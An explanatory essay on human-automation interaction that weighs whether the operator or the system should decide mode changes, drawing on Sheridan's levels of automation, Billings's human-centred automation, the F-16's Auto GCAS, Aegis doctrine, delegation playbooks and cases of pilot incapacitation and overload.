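# Who should decide mode changes in automated systems: the operator or the system

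## What a mode change is and who can start, stop or reverse it

Many machines, including airliners, cars, nuclear reactors and medical devices, can run in more than one mode. A mode is a setting that determines which tasks the operator does, which tasks the automation does, and how the automation does them. For example, an airliner's pilots usually control both the lateral and the vertical path during take-off. They may let the automation control the vertical path in the climb and both paths in the cruise, then take one of them back for the descent. The operator usually changes the mode, but engineers can also build a system that changes it on its own. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued since the 1970s over when a system should be allowed to do so.

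The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter can take control from the pilot. It runs in the background while the pilot flies. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes algorithms that combine navigation, aircraft performance and stored terrain data to work out whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If it is, the pilot sees chevrons converging on the head-up display and hears a warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A pilot who responds with a hard enough recovery keeps control. If the pilot does nothing, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at five g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, lists "do not interfere" among the design rules. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and hold close formation without the system intervening,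 and it may act only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

Flying by hand while the computer monitors is one mode, and automatic recovery is another. Invocation is starting a change between modes, and authority is the power to decide on that change. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) distinguishes authority from assignment (which party performs a task) and responsibility (which party answers for the outcome). The three can belong to different parties. For example, a pilot may assign the flying to an autopilot and still hold the authority to take it back.

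### Trading control and sharing it

In the F-16, the whole task of flying the aircraft passes from one party to the other and back. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, called this trading of control. When person and machine work on the same task at the same time, they are sharing control. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, divides sharing into three kinds. In extension, one party adds to what the other can do, as power steering does for a driver. In relief, the machine takes some of the load, as when a lane-keeping system adds torque to the driver's steering. In partitioning, each party takes a separate part of the task, as when the driver steers and the car holds its speed.

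Trading control raises the question of authority more sharply than sharing it does, because someone or something has to decide when the task changes hands. The engineering paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that most earlier collision systems on fighters warned the pilot and depended on the pilot to act, whereas the new system, Auto GCAS, would also take control, fly the aircraft clear and return control to the pilot. Trading and sharing can still overlap in practice. The first pilot Auto GCAS saved was also pulling on the stick, and reached seven g where the computer alone would have used five.

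Researchers also classify automation by who can change its mode. They call it adaptable if only the operator can, and adaptive if the system can do so in response to events or to the operator's condition. Feigh and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work by Opperman and then treat both kinds together. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also call both kinds "adaptive". They count the operator's command as one of several triggers, and say that most of the literature agrees with them. A favourable result for "adaptive automation" may therefore concern a machine that never changed mode on its own, which makes it hard to use as evidence about who should have authority.

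Some mode changes fall outside both categories. Inagaki imagines pilots who have set up an automatic landing when the controller tells them that, because of strong winds, they must switch to the opposite runway. That runway lacks the equipment for automatic landings, so they have to disconnect the autopilot and fly a stressful approach over mountains by hand. The division of work is dynamic because it changed during the flight. But Inagaki does not call it adaptive, because nobody changed it to improve performance or to keep the pilots' workload within bounds (if anything, their workload went up).

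### Ten levels, and the gap between five and six

The usual scale for how much a system may do without the operator's approval comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Sheridan later condensed the scale to roughly the following form.

| Level | What the system does | What the operator can do before it acts |
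|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Do the whole task |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow the suggestion or ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the operator objects within a limited time | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Nothing |
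| 8 | Acts, then informs the operator if asked | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the operator if it selects to do so | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | Nothing |

According to Inagaki, the operator has final authority up to level 5, but not from level 6 upward. Designs at level 6 or above therefore violate the principle of human-centred automation that the human must always have final authority.

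The line falls between levels 5 and 6 because the two levels treat an operator's silence differently. An alert operator with time to think can refuse a change at either level, but if the operator does not answer, a level 5 system does nothing and a level 6 system goes ahead. Operators may be silent because they agree, are busy, missed the message or have lost consciousness. A level 5 system would let an unconscious pilot fly into the ground while it waited for approval. A level 6 system would save that pilot, but it would also act against the wishes of a conscious pilot who was too busy to object. Most of the dispute over mode changes is about which of these two failures to accept.

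Inagaki places Auto GCAS at level 6. Airliner systems for similar dangers are lower on the scale. The traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS, is at level 4. It instructs pilots to climb or descend, and they are expected to begin within five seconds, but they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. TCAS can't move the aircraft itself, and the ground proximity warning system can't fly the escape manoeuvre either.

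McDaniel, writing on military cockpits in 1988, used a ten-level scale that is numbered differently from Sheridan's. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes McDaniel's level 6 as "consent automation", in which the system displays what it is about to do and waits for the pilot's agreement. That is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. A "level 6" system may or may not need the operator's agreement before it acts, depending on which scale the writer is using.

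Feigh and colleagues object more fundamentally that levels of automation do not capture differences in authority and responsibility at all. They point to an older contrast from aviation between management by permission, in which the automation performs a task only after the operator allows it, and management by exception, in which it goes ahead unless the operator steps in. The automation may do exactly the same work under both rules, with the only difference being who has the final say.

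### Proposing, starting, vetoing, overriding

Arguments about who should "control" a mode change often run together four powers that a designer can hand out separately.

The weakest power is proposing a change, which is the only one TCAS has. A system that can only propose changes can annoy or mislead the operator, but it can't take a task away.

Invocation, in the strict sense, is the power to start a mode change. In adaptable automation, only the operator can start one. In adaptive automation, the system can too, though not always for every change. For example, a designer might let a car's automation take over braking on its own but require the driver's consent before it takes over steering.

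A veto stops a change that the system has announced but not yet made. It works only if the operator has enough time to use it. An operator who needs four seconds to understand an announcement but gets two cannot veto the change in time, and in practice works with a level 7 system. An operator can also veto a change by acting first, without explicitly refusing it. In Inagaki's account of the fighter, the pilot prevents the computer from taking over by flying the recovery before it does.

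An operator overrides a system after it has begun to act, by cancelling the action or overpowering it. Overriding is harder to do well than vetoing, because the aircraft or car is already moving in a way the operator did not choose, and the operator has to work out what is happening before correcting it. The ten-level scale does not cover overrides, so two systems at level 7 may differ in whether the operator can stop them once they have begun. McDaniel's "monitored automation" is one extreme, in which the pilot can watch a series of automatic operations but cannot change them.

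Published accounts of Auto GCAS differ on whether the pilot can override it. Lockheed Martin mentions a pilot override function. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilot can pull harder than the system does and can also disable it. But EAA's *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (2018), published by an association of private pilots, says the system will "lock" the pilot's controls until the aircraft has cleared the terrain. The first two accounts are consistent with each other and come from the manufacturer and a magazine that covers the Air Force closely, so pilots probably do keep some power to override. In all three accounts, the system can start the recovery without permission.

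### Three logics of invocation, and the Aegis ship

In 1985 Barnes and Grossman, working on electronic warfare for the US Navy, described three ways an event could trigger automation. Parasuraman and colleagues give the fullest account of these methods.

Under emergency logic, the system acts without the pilot starting the action or intervening, for example when the aircraft detects a surface-to-air missile inside a critical distance. Executive logic automates every step leading up to the decision and leaves the decision to the pilot. Automated display logic takes over handling non-critical information when a particular event is coming, so that the pilot can attend to what matters most.

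Feigh and colleagues say that emergency logic moves control from the human to the automation, while executive logic leaves it where it was. Inagaki puts executive logic at level 5 and emergency logic at level 7 or higher. He also puts automated display logic at level 7 or higher, because the computer judges which tasks are non-critical and operators usually have no part in that judgement. A system can thus exercise a good deal of authority by determining what the pilot looks at, even if the pilot keeps control of every weapon and control surface.

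Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, has modes that correspond closely to these logics. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In automatic special mode, which follows executive logic, the system prepares a missile for firing when a critical event occurs, such as an enemy aircraft reaching a specified range, but the operator has to press the fire button. In fully automated mode, which follows emergency logic, the ship's defences act without the operator because a person may not have time to complete the necessary steps.

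Aegis follows a small set of rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, and the ship's commander sets them for the conditions at hand. In the fully automated mode, the system starts the change at the moment of firing, but the commander has already exercised authority by choosing the rules in calmer conditions. How much control this gives the commander depends on how well he or she understands what the rules will do. Parasuraman and colleagues note that the designers deliberately kept the rule base small and simple so that the planner could understand what the rules would lead to. They add that the rules might still interact in unforeseen ways in a complicated environment.

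None of the three logics describes Auto GCAS exactly. Emergency logic gives the pilot no time to veto, and executive logic does not act if the pilot cannot respond. Level 6 falls between emergency and executive logic.

### What sets off a change

A system that is allowed to start a mode change needs a rule for when to do it. Inagaki writes such rules in the form "if this happens, hand that function over". A rule might give a task to the automation when an emergency begins, or return one to the operator when their workload falls below a set value. The conditions in these rules fall into three groups.

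Critical events are the simplest triggers. The system looks for something in the world or the machine, such as a missile, an engine failure or rising terrain, and needs no information about the operator. Designers can tie these triggers directly to military tactics or emergency procedures. The weakness is that the system takes over whether or not the event would overload the operator, so it will relieve some operators who would have coped.

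A system can also start a mode change based on measurements of the operator, such as performance, heart rate or other signs of workload. These measurements are meant to capture changes that no designer predicted, and differences between a superb pilot and an average one. They tend to come late, because performance has to drop before anyone can measure the drop.

Models of the operator estimate workload or intentions from a theory of how people do the task. A good model might predict trouble before it shows. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that the method is only as good as its theory, and that a complicated job may need many models. They suggest that combining the three families could offset the weaknesses of each.

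The same trigger can be paired with different levels of system authority. A heart-rate monitor could prompt a suggestion at level 4 or an immediate takeover at level 7. A mode change also needs a rule for when it ends. Feigh and colleagues find that earlier research focused on when to engage automation and much less on how long to keep it engaged and when to disengage it, even though unexpected autopilot disconnections have contributed to accidents. The end is easy to define for Auto GCAS, because the aircraft is either clear of the ground or it isn't, but there is no equally clear sign that an overloaded control-room operator is ready to take a task back.

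### From fixed lists to changing allocation

Designers once treated the division of work between people and machines as fixed during operation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint lights and sounds, improvising and exercising judgement. Machines responded faster, repeated routine tasks without trouble and could do many things at once. The natural way to use such a list was to assign each task permanently to whichever was better at it. Other designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, or compared the cost of a machine with a worker's wage.

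Each of these methods determines who does what, but not when. Inagaki objects that people who are better than a machine at some task are not better at it all the time, because they get tired and run short of time. He also gives the example of an airliner with two functions to allocate, lateral and vertical navigation. If the division were fixed for the entire flight, a designer would have four choices, from automating neither function to automating both, and no airline could sensibly use any of them.

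The alternative came from a 1974 project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, sponsored by the US Air Force at the University of Illinois. William Rouse, who worked on the project, later recalled that the team at first focused on getting the technology to work and gave little thought to how pilots would deal with it. Then they found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Fitts's list didn't help, because either could often do the task acceptably. Rouse concluded that a task need not be permanently assigned to one of them, and in 1977 he proposed shifting tasks between operator and computer from moment to moment to keep the operator's workload near a suitable level.

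Rouse reports that pilots who heard the idea in 1974 and 1975 responded with anything from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found them "quite positive but still conservative".

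## The case for keeping the operator in charge

The user-in-charge principle leaves decisions about mode changes to the operator. On a strict reading, only the operator may start a mode change. On a looser reading, the system may start one too, but never against the operator's will. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Charles Billings's 1991 report for NASA, gives the best-known version of the reasoning behind the principle. Billings returned to that reasoning in a 1997 book.

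### From responsibility to predictable automation

Highly automated airliners with two pilots had been in service for ten years when Billings wrote, and he found no evidence that they had made flying less safe. But he was concerned about a new class of accidents and incidents that came from the way pilots and automation worked together. The Air Transport Association, the trade body of the US airlines, had complained in 1989 that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine. Billings proposed human-centred automation, which he defined as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". He thought of automation as a tool that might be able to learn and to carry out a task independently, but the operator would still manage and direct it. A fully robotic aircraft is not human-centred by this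 definition, because no person has a critical role in it once the designers have finished.

Billings takes it as an axiom of civil aviation that the pilot in command bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. US regulations give the pilot almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. He argues that to command effectively, a pilot has to be involved in the operation, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that fly it. Involvement requires a steady flow of information about the state and progress of the flight. Because automated systems can fail, the pilot must also be able to monitor them. Monitoring means comparing what the automation does with what the pilot expects it to do, so the automation has to be predictable.

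He also says that the automation must monitor the pilot, since people fail too, and that each must have information about the other's intent, because neither can detect the other's mistakes without it.

A system that changes mode on its own can break this chain near its end. A pilot who doesn't know which mode the autopilot is in can't say what it should do next or tell a failure from normal behaviour, and is only nominally in command. But the chain doesn't require the pilot to start every change. Billings mentions, without objecting, that yaw dampers, which counter an unwanted swing of the nose when a jet banks, work on their own in all jet aircraft, and that pilots can switch them off. His principles support the looser reading of the user-in-charge principle better than the strict one.

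The phrase "human-centred" has also come to mean much more than command. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, lists nineteen things it can mean. One is keeping the human as the final authority over the automation, and another is engineering the automation to reduce human error and keep people's responses as uniform as possible. These can conflict, since a pilot with final authority can make an error that the automation would have prevented. According to Prinzel, Sheridan suggested that "human-centred automation" was an oxymoron. Billings answered that the design should centre on people because they are responsible for what automation brings about.

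### Whoever must answer should have the authority

It seems unfair to make people answer for an outcome they had no power to change. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) argues that turning an active controller into a passive monitor of automation can be a poor design choice, especially when society still holds that person responsible for the result. A system that can change the mode against the operator's wishes worsens this mismatch between responsibility and control, because the operator then answers for actions he or she tried to prevent.

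In 1994 Billings and David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, applied this argument to adaptive automation. In a passage that Prinzel quotes, they called adaptive automation, as it then existed, "a potentially serious threat" to the authority that pilots need to meet their responsibility for safety. This description covers only the technology of the time, so a better system might be less of a threat. But better engineering would not obviously remove the objection, because even a very good system reduces the pilot's authority when it overrules the pilot.

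The argument shows that authority and responsibility should go together, but not that the operator should have both. A regulator could also match them by making the manufacturer or the airline, instead of the pilot, responsible for changes the system makes. Defenders of the operator can fairly reply that the pilot keeps a claim to the authority until somebody does this. Their reply is much weaker when the pilot has lost consciousness, because the pilot then cannot use any authority and nobody would blame him or her for what followed.

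When Billings wrote, some airliners already had computers between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. Designers used them for "envelope protection", which keeps the aircraft within set limits whatever the pilot does with the stick. Billings describes a "shift in responsibility" from the pilot to the system. He asks whether pilots who believe the system protects them from control errors will, over time, pay less attention to the limits. If they do, giving the system authority over rare events also changes how pilots fly the rest of the time, when they still have authority.

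### What the operator knows and the sensors don't

Billings also argued that airlines should keep pilots, even though automation could already do nearly all of the continuous control, because aviation is not a fully controlled system. Weather moves unpredictably, aircraft break in ways their designers did not imagine, and small anomalies in procedure can have effects that someone has to sort out on the spot. People can pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and organise what they see into concepts, so they can cope with failures nobody planned for.

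Part of this argument is dated. Billings wrote in 1991 that computers could not learn from experience and respond to new situations except in narrow and well-understood domains, and those domains have since become much wider. The argument that operators may have information the system lacks depends less on the computer's ability. In Inagaki's runway example, the pilots learned of the change from a controller. A system without access to that conversation would have had no reason to change anything, however well it reasoned. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, give similar reasons for keeping a human override on lethal military systems. The commander's goals may change, the target may turn out to be on one's own side, or something may happen that the automation cannot handle.

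However, the system also has information the operator lacks. Billings acknowledges that unaided pilots cannot sense much of what they need to fly, and that for some critical tasks they cannot decide or act in the time available. He credits ground proximity warnings, which became standard on airliners from 1975, with a sharp fall in the number of aircraft that pilots flew into the ground while fully in control of them. Knowledge is therefore a reason to give authority to whichever party has better information for the decision. That will usually be the pilot when the runway changes, but it may well be the system when there is rising terrain in cloud.

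Defenders of operator control can still argue that someone has to judge whether the operator or the system has better information, and that the operator is in the better position to judge. This is plausible when the operator has time to compare a warning with other evidence. A pilot with a few seconds left can do little more than trust the warning or ignore it.

### Who watches a system that can act alone

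Billings says that flight-critical computers are likely to fail in unpredicted ways and at unpredictable times. If such a computer can also change the mode, the operator has to watch for wrong mode changes as well as wrong control movements. This extra monitoring offsets some of the work that the automation saves. Woods calls automation "strong" when it has authority and acts on its own, and Prinzel cites several researchers who found that strong automation creates new demands of this kind.

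People are poor at this sort of monitoring, which is a problem for both sides of the argument. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to engage it. In one condition, a decision aid listed the possible pairings with relevant facts, such as distances, and left the choice open. In the others, it ranked all the pairings, offered the best three, or recommended one. The aid was right 80 per cent of the time for some participants and 60 per cent for others.

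Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate when the aid was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell drastically in all three conditions where the aid had ranked or recommended options, but not where it had only given information. The drop was larger when the aid was 80 per cent reliable than when it was 60 per cent reliable. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain that operators who seldom see an aid fail come to rely on it too much and follow it uncritically when it is wrong.

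Defenders of operator authority can argue from this result that if people can't reliably catch the errors of a system that is usually right, it is dangerous to let that system act alone and count on them to step in. But every participant in the experiment had the final decision, and they still made the aid's mistakes. An operator can hold authority without exercising it, and this becomes more likely as the system becomes more reliable. Billings saw the same pattern in airline cockpits. Designers had installed altitude alerts and similar devices as a second line of defence, but after long periods of dependable service, these devices became the pilots' main source of warning.

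Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reach a moderate conclusion. They would highly automate the gathering and analysis of information but limit the automation of decisions about safety or lethal force, so that the operator helps make those decisions as well as approving them. This requires more than giving the operator a right to refuse, and it takes more of the operator's time.

### Changes the operator did not ask for

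An operator who starts a mode change knows it has happened, but may not know when the system starts one. This was Billings and Woods's other main objection in 1994. They argued that automation designed around technology had tended to reduce pilots' involvement in their tasks, and with it their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen). They also warned that pilots might be unable to predict what a truly adaptive system would do.

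An adaptive system is harder to predict because the same action by the pilot can have different effects depending on what the system has inferred. The MD-11 airliner, which was entering service when Billings wrote, adapted in a limited way. In certain phases of flight, it tried to infer the pilots' intentions and adjusted the aircraft and engines to match the recommended procedure. A pilot with an unusual but good reason to depart from the procedure would have to notice the adjustment, work out why it had happened and undo it.

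Woods calls automation "silent" when it gives no feedback about its activities. Much of the force of this objection depends on the system being both strong and silent, but a strong system can give feedback. If it announces a change clearly, the operator can know about the change without having started it. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 2000 to 2025, found healthier trust when the operator's state or an event triggered the changes, the system made them transparent, and the operator could quickly override them. Problems appeared when the system switched in response to the operator's performance and did so opaquely or at a bad moment.

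An operator can start a mode change without understanding it. Billings notes that the newest autopilots had a great many modes that pilots had to understand, and he cites accidents in which the automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.

The objection is strong against silent mode changes and weaker against announced ones. It still has some force against announced changes because an announcement takes attention, and the system is most likely to make one when the operator has little to spare. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo concede that unpredictable changes might increase the workload they were meant to reduce. They add that several simulation studies suggest otherwise, but say they do not know whether the results would hold in real operations.

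### Practice and confidence

Operators whose systems overrule them may also lose practice, and with it the confidence to take over when they have to. Loss of manual skill is a common complaint about automation, and Prinzel lists it alongside complacency and lower job satisfaction. But skill fades because people stop doing a task, regardless of who switched the automation on. A pilot who is fully in charge and chooses the autopilot on every flight loses practice too. An adaptive system could in principle preserve skill better by handing a task back during quiet periods, and Prinzel lists maintaining manual skill among the benefits that supporters of such systems promise. Johnson found that badly designed switching can make it harder for people to retain skills, which is evidence against only some adaptive systems.

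The effect on confidence and willingness is more plausible but harder to document. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expect that many operators, especially those who value their skill at manual control, will not accept a computer controlling when they may use automation. Such resistance can be useful. Billings describes early autopilots that could follow radio beacons but flew roughly when passing over them. Airline pilots took pride in giving passengers a smooth ride, so they steered by heading near the beacons or turned the function off. Because pilots could refuse to use it, poor automation did little harm while engineers improved it, though pilots could also refuse good automation merely out of pride.

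### Delegation and the playbook

If the operator has to approve everything, automation saves little work. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) tried to solve this by copying how people supervise other people. A manager who delegates a task remains in charge of it without approving each step. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller says this relationship requires the supervisor to keep responsibility for the outcome and enough authority to match. The supervisor must also be able to choose how detailed the instructions are, know what the subordinate can and cannot do, and share with the subordinate a language for talking about tasks. The subordinate must be free to make decisions within set limits.

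For machines, the shared language is a model that breaks each task into progressively smaller tasks. The operator can give instructions at any level by naming a goal, choosing a plan, ruling out or requiring certain actions, or stating priorities. The system then works out the rest within those instructions or reports that it can't.

Miller calls one system of this kind a Playbook, after the set plays of a sports team. A coach can call a play in a word or two because the players already know most of what it involves. In a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft, the operator first chooses one of three types of mission. An operator who chooses "airfield denial" must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. A planning program fills in the remaining steps and reports if the plan is impossible, for example because the target is beyond the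 aircraft's fuel range. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator who wants more control can also specify which aircraft to use, whether they approach in formation or dispersed, and which points they fly through.

The operator can also vary how freely the system may act. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes seven degrees of authority, from no authority to full authority with no duty to report. They resemble Sheridan's levels, except that the supervisor can set a different one for each part of a job. In a mission to photograph a target, the system might need approval for its choice of aircraft and its take-off plan, have full authority over the route, and only be allowed to recommend how to take the picture. Miller treats the resources a subordinate may use as a separate matter. An assistant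 who can spend $5,000 without asking has more autonomy than one who must ask about anything over $100, even if both have the same task.

Delegation doesn't remove the trade-off between workload and predictability, but it lets the operator choose how to make it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain that when the system decides on mode changes, the operator has less to do but finds the system less predictable, and that the reverse holds when the operator decides. An operator can safely give a more competent system larger tasks in one instruction, but will then know less about how the system will carry them out. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, accepts that people usually cannot be aware of everything the automation is doing, and why, if it is to save them any mental work. This concession matters because Billings's chain depends on the operator being informed. Miller answers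 that the act of delegating should determine what the operator needs to hear about.

In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) set a more ambitious goal than earlier work: delegation to machines should have all the flexibility of a human supervisor. However, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much information a system gave about its workings, and these operators used the automation no more accurately than those with a fixed setting. The experiment concerned information rather than mode changes, but it is a reason not to assume that operators will set a system well just because they are free to.

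Miller acknowledged that his prototypes had reached only the proof-of-concept stage and that no rigorous trials with operators had yet shown that they improved performance. He also pointed out that delegating to a badly trained subordinate can make more work than it saves. By 2007 Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo could cite preliminary evidence of benefits from studies of people supervising several unmanned vehicles, but they were unsure whether the benefits would persist under high workload and stress.

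### Asking for help in advance

The main objection to the user-in-charge principle concerns high workload. Rouse thought the system would often have to start a mode change, because the operators who most need help have the least time to ask for it. Studies that Billings cites suggest that automation may reduce workload during cruise, when it is already fairly low, and raise it during climb and descent near airports, when it is already high. He wasn't sure whether this was inherent in automation or a result of poor interfaces. Either way, operators who must request every mode change have an extra task when they are already busy.

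Before a flight or mission, when operators have time to think, they can tell the system what to take over and under what conditions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend software for this purpose and give the example of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for US Army helicopter pilots. The commander of an Aegis ship does much the same by setting the doctrine in advance. Because the system starts the change itself when the conditions arise, this approach fails the strict reading of the user-in-charge principle. It can still satisfy the looser reading, since the system is following the operator's instructions.

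Advance consent can cover an operator who has lost consciousness. If a fighter pilot knows what Auto GCAS does, could switch it off and takes off with it on, it is hard to say that the computer acts against the pilot's will when it later pulls the aircraft away from the ground. The two sides have little to disagree about in a case like this, because the condition is narrow, the pilot can understand it beforehand, and almost no pilot would want a different result.

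Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also disagree with Inagaki about how much an operator's silence can authorise. They advise designers to begin with adaptive systems that leave decision authority with the operator, and they include both systems that ask permission and systems that announce a change and proceed unless overridden. Under Inagaki's classification, the second kind already takes final authority from the operator. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo have the stronger position if the operator agreed beforehand that silence would mean yes, but Inagaki's classification seems more accurate if a designer made that rule and the operator merely works under it. As an exception, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo require no permission for specific tactical and safety responses that protect the crew.

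Advance consent works less well for conditions nobody foresaw. Miller proposes letting supervisors state general priorities, which he calls a policy, when they cannot predict the particular situation. In his system for sharing out a battlefield communications network, a commander gives each kind of request a value. Requests for weather information might get 0.2, while those for weather information from a certain satellite for a certain reconnaissance task might get 0.8. The computer goes down the list from most specific to most general and uses the first entry that fits. In Miller's illustration, the last entry fits any request and gives it 0.1.

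With that last entry, the system can rank every request, including kinds the commander never thought about. An urgent request of a new kind would get 0.1 and wait behind routine traffic. The commander authorised this only in the sense of having written the rule, and never made a judgement about that request. This is awkward for anyone who accepts Billings's reasons for keeping people in aircraft, because pilots are there largely to deal with what the designers did not anticipate. Pilots who give their instructions in advance have to anticipate everything themselves, as designers do.

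Consent can also go out of date. A crew may set a rule in the morning for a mission that has changed by the afternoon, forget that the rule exists, or hand over to another crew that never agreed to it. The older an instruction is, the less reliable it is as a guide to what the operator wants now. Designers can reduce this problem by having instructions expire or by asking operators to confirm them in quiet periods, but this brings back some of the work that delegation was supposed to save.

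An override offers some protection against both problems, since an operator who sees that an old instruction no longer fits can step in. But Miller warns that a person may not be able to intervene in time, and that intervening could make the system unstable. He leaves the supervisor to manage these risks, and adds that the supervisor "might need some assistance in it".

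## The case for system authority when the operator is incapacitated or overloaded

In a 1988 passage that Inagaki quotes, Rouse argued for letting the system start some mode changes. He wrote that when people most need an aid, they "will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Anyone with enough attention left to instruct and monitor it could probably do the task with little or no help. If the system waited for requests, they would therefore come mostly from operators who could manage without it. Rouse concluded that the aid will have to start the change when excess demands on the operator have created the need for help. Inagaki says only that this may be rational in some cases.

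The argument depends on how much effort a request takes. Rouse had in mind an operator who must instruct the aid and then watch it, which can be nearly as much work as doing the task. Pressing one button is far less work than flying an approach, and Miller designed his plays so that a few selections would be enough. A very busy operator may still manage that. But even an easy request doesn't help operators who are unconscious or haven't noticed that they are in trouble. So the argument is strongest for incapacitation, although Rouse wrote it about overload.

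### Why incapacitation and overload are different cases

In October 1999 the pilots of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart stopped answering air traffic controllers. The aircraft flew on for nearly four hours, and fighter pilots who intercepted it saw what looked like frost on the windshields. It then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the pilots.

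Billings's reasons for leaving authority with the pilot do not apply to a flight like this. The Learjet's pilots were incapacitated, so they had no opinion for a system to overrule and no private knowledge that would have made their choice better than the system's. Even a mediocre automatic landing system would have given the people on board a better chance of surviving.

Overloaded operators can still make good judgements. Inagaki notes that operators under heavy load can perform very well on their main task by neglecting functions they consider less critical. A pilot who ignores a radio call while dealing with an engine fire has probably made a sensible choice, but a computer would have difficulty distinguishing that pilot from one who has forgotten the radio. The system may help by answering the call, but if it interferes with how the pilot handles the fire, it may override a correct decision.

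Suppose an automatic system lands safely nine times in ten, a healthy pilot does so 99 times in 100, and an unconscious pilot never does. If there is a 9 per cent chance that the pilot is unconscious, leaving the pilot in charge gives a safe landing about 90 per cent of the time (0.91 × 0.99), the same as the system's rate. Above 9 per cent, the system should take over, even if the pilot is probably conscious. Now suppose the pilot is certainly conscious but overloaded, and lands safely 95 times in 100 instead of 99. Giving the system control would then make the flight more dangerous, even if it detected overload perfectly.

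These figures are invented, and they ignore the chance that a conscious pilot would step in and correct the system. But they show that a system for incapacitated operators only has to be better than nobody, while a system for overloaded operators has to be better than a competent person having a hard time. (Whether sensors can tell the two states apart is a further difficulty.)

A simulation of a reactor emergency gives some support to letting the system act without permission when the operator is overloaded. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled the response to a ruptured steam generator tube, as Inagaki describes. For one step, shutting off the coolant flow in a particular pipe, they compared a system that needed the operator's approval (level 5 on Sheridan's scale), one that went ahead unless the operator objected (level 6) and one that acted first and informed the operator afterwards (level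 7). They ran the simulation many times, varying the assumed reliability of the operators and the automation.

Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish, and level 7 gave the lowest mental workload. Asking for permission was best on neither measure. This fits Rouse's argument, since a request for approval is one more thing to deal with. However, the workload figures came from a theory of how tasks compete for attention, not from people in a control room. The simulation therefore shows that Rouse's reasoning is consistent with that theory, but not that real operators would do better.

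### Hazards that leave too little time

Another argument for system authority applies even to operators who are alert and have no other tasks. A person needs time to notice a warning, understand it, decide what to do and move the controls. If the hazard arrives sooner than that, a warning alone can't help.

The time an operator has to respond to a warning varies widely. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) compares several warning systems. The enhanced ground proximity warning system on airliners gives a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision with terrain and a more urgent alert 20 to 30 seconds before. A TCAS instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before two aircraft would be closest. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before the crash. Drivers also have much less training than airline pilots, so they tend to be less prepared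 to use the little time they have.

Professionals face very short deadlines too. Under the standard rule for an engine failure during the take-off roll, the pilot stops if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continues if it has reached V1. The rule is simple, but Inagaki says that pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and pull back the throttles. Aegis ships have a fully automated mode because their crews can also face very short deadlines.

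A short deadline also makes the system's mistakes harder to correct, because an operator who has no time to respond to the hazard has no time to veto a wrong response either. The argument from time therefore depends on how well the system can recognise the hazard. It also does not apply when there is plenty of time. On the Learjet, a system could have spent several minutes trying to rouse the pilots before it changed anything, and lost very little.

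Sometimes the system can save time by completing what the operator has begun. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground proximity warning and tried to climb, but they did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier to slow the aircraft and help it descend. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the crash could have been avoided if the speed brake had retracted automatically when the pilots applied full thrust, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and the speed brake at once.

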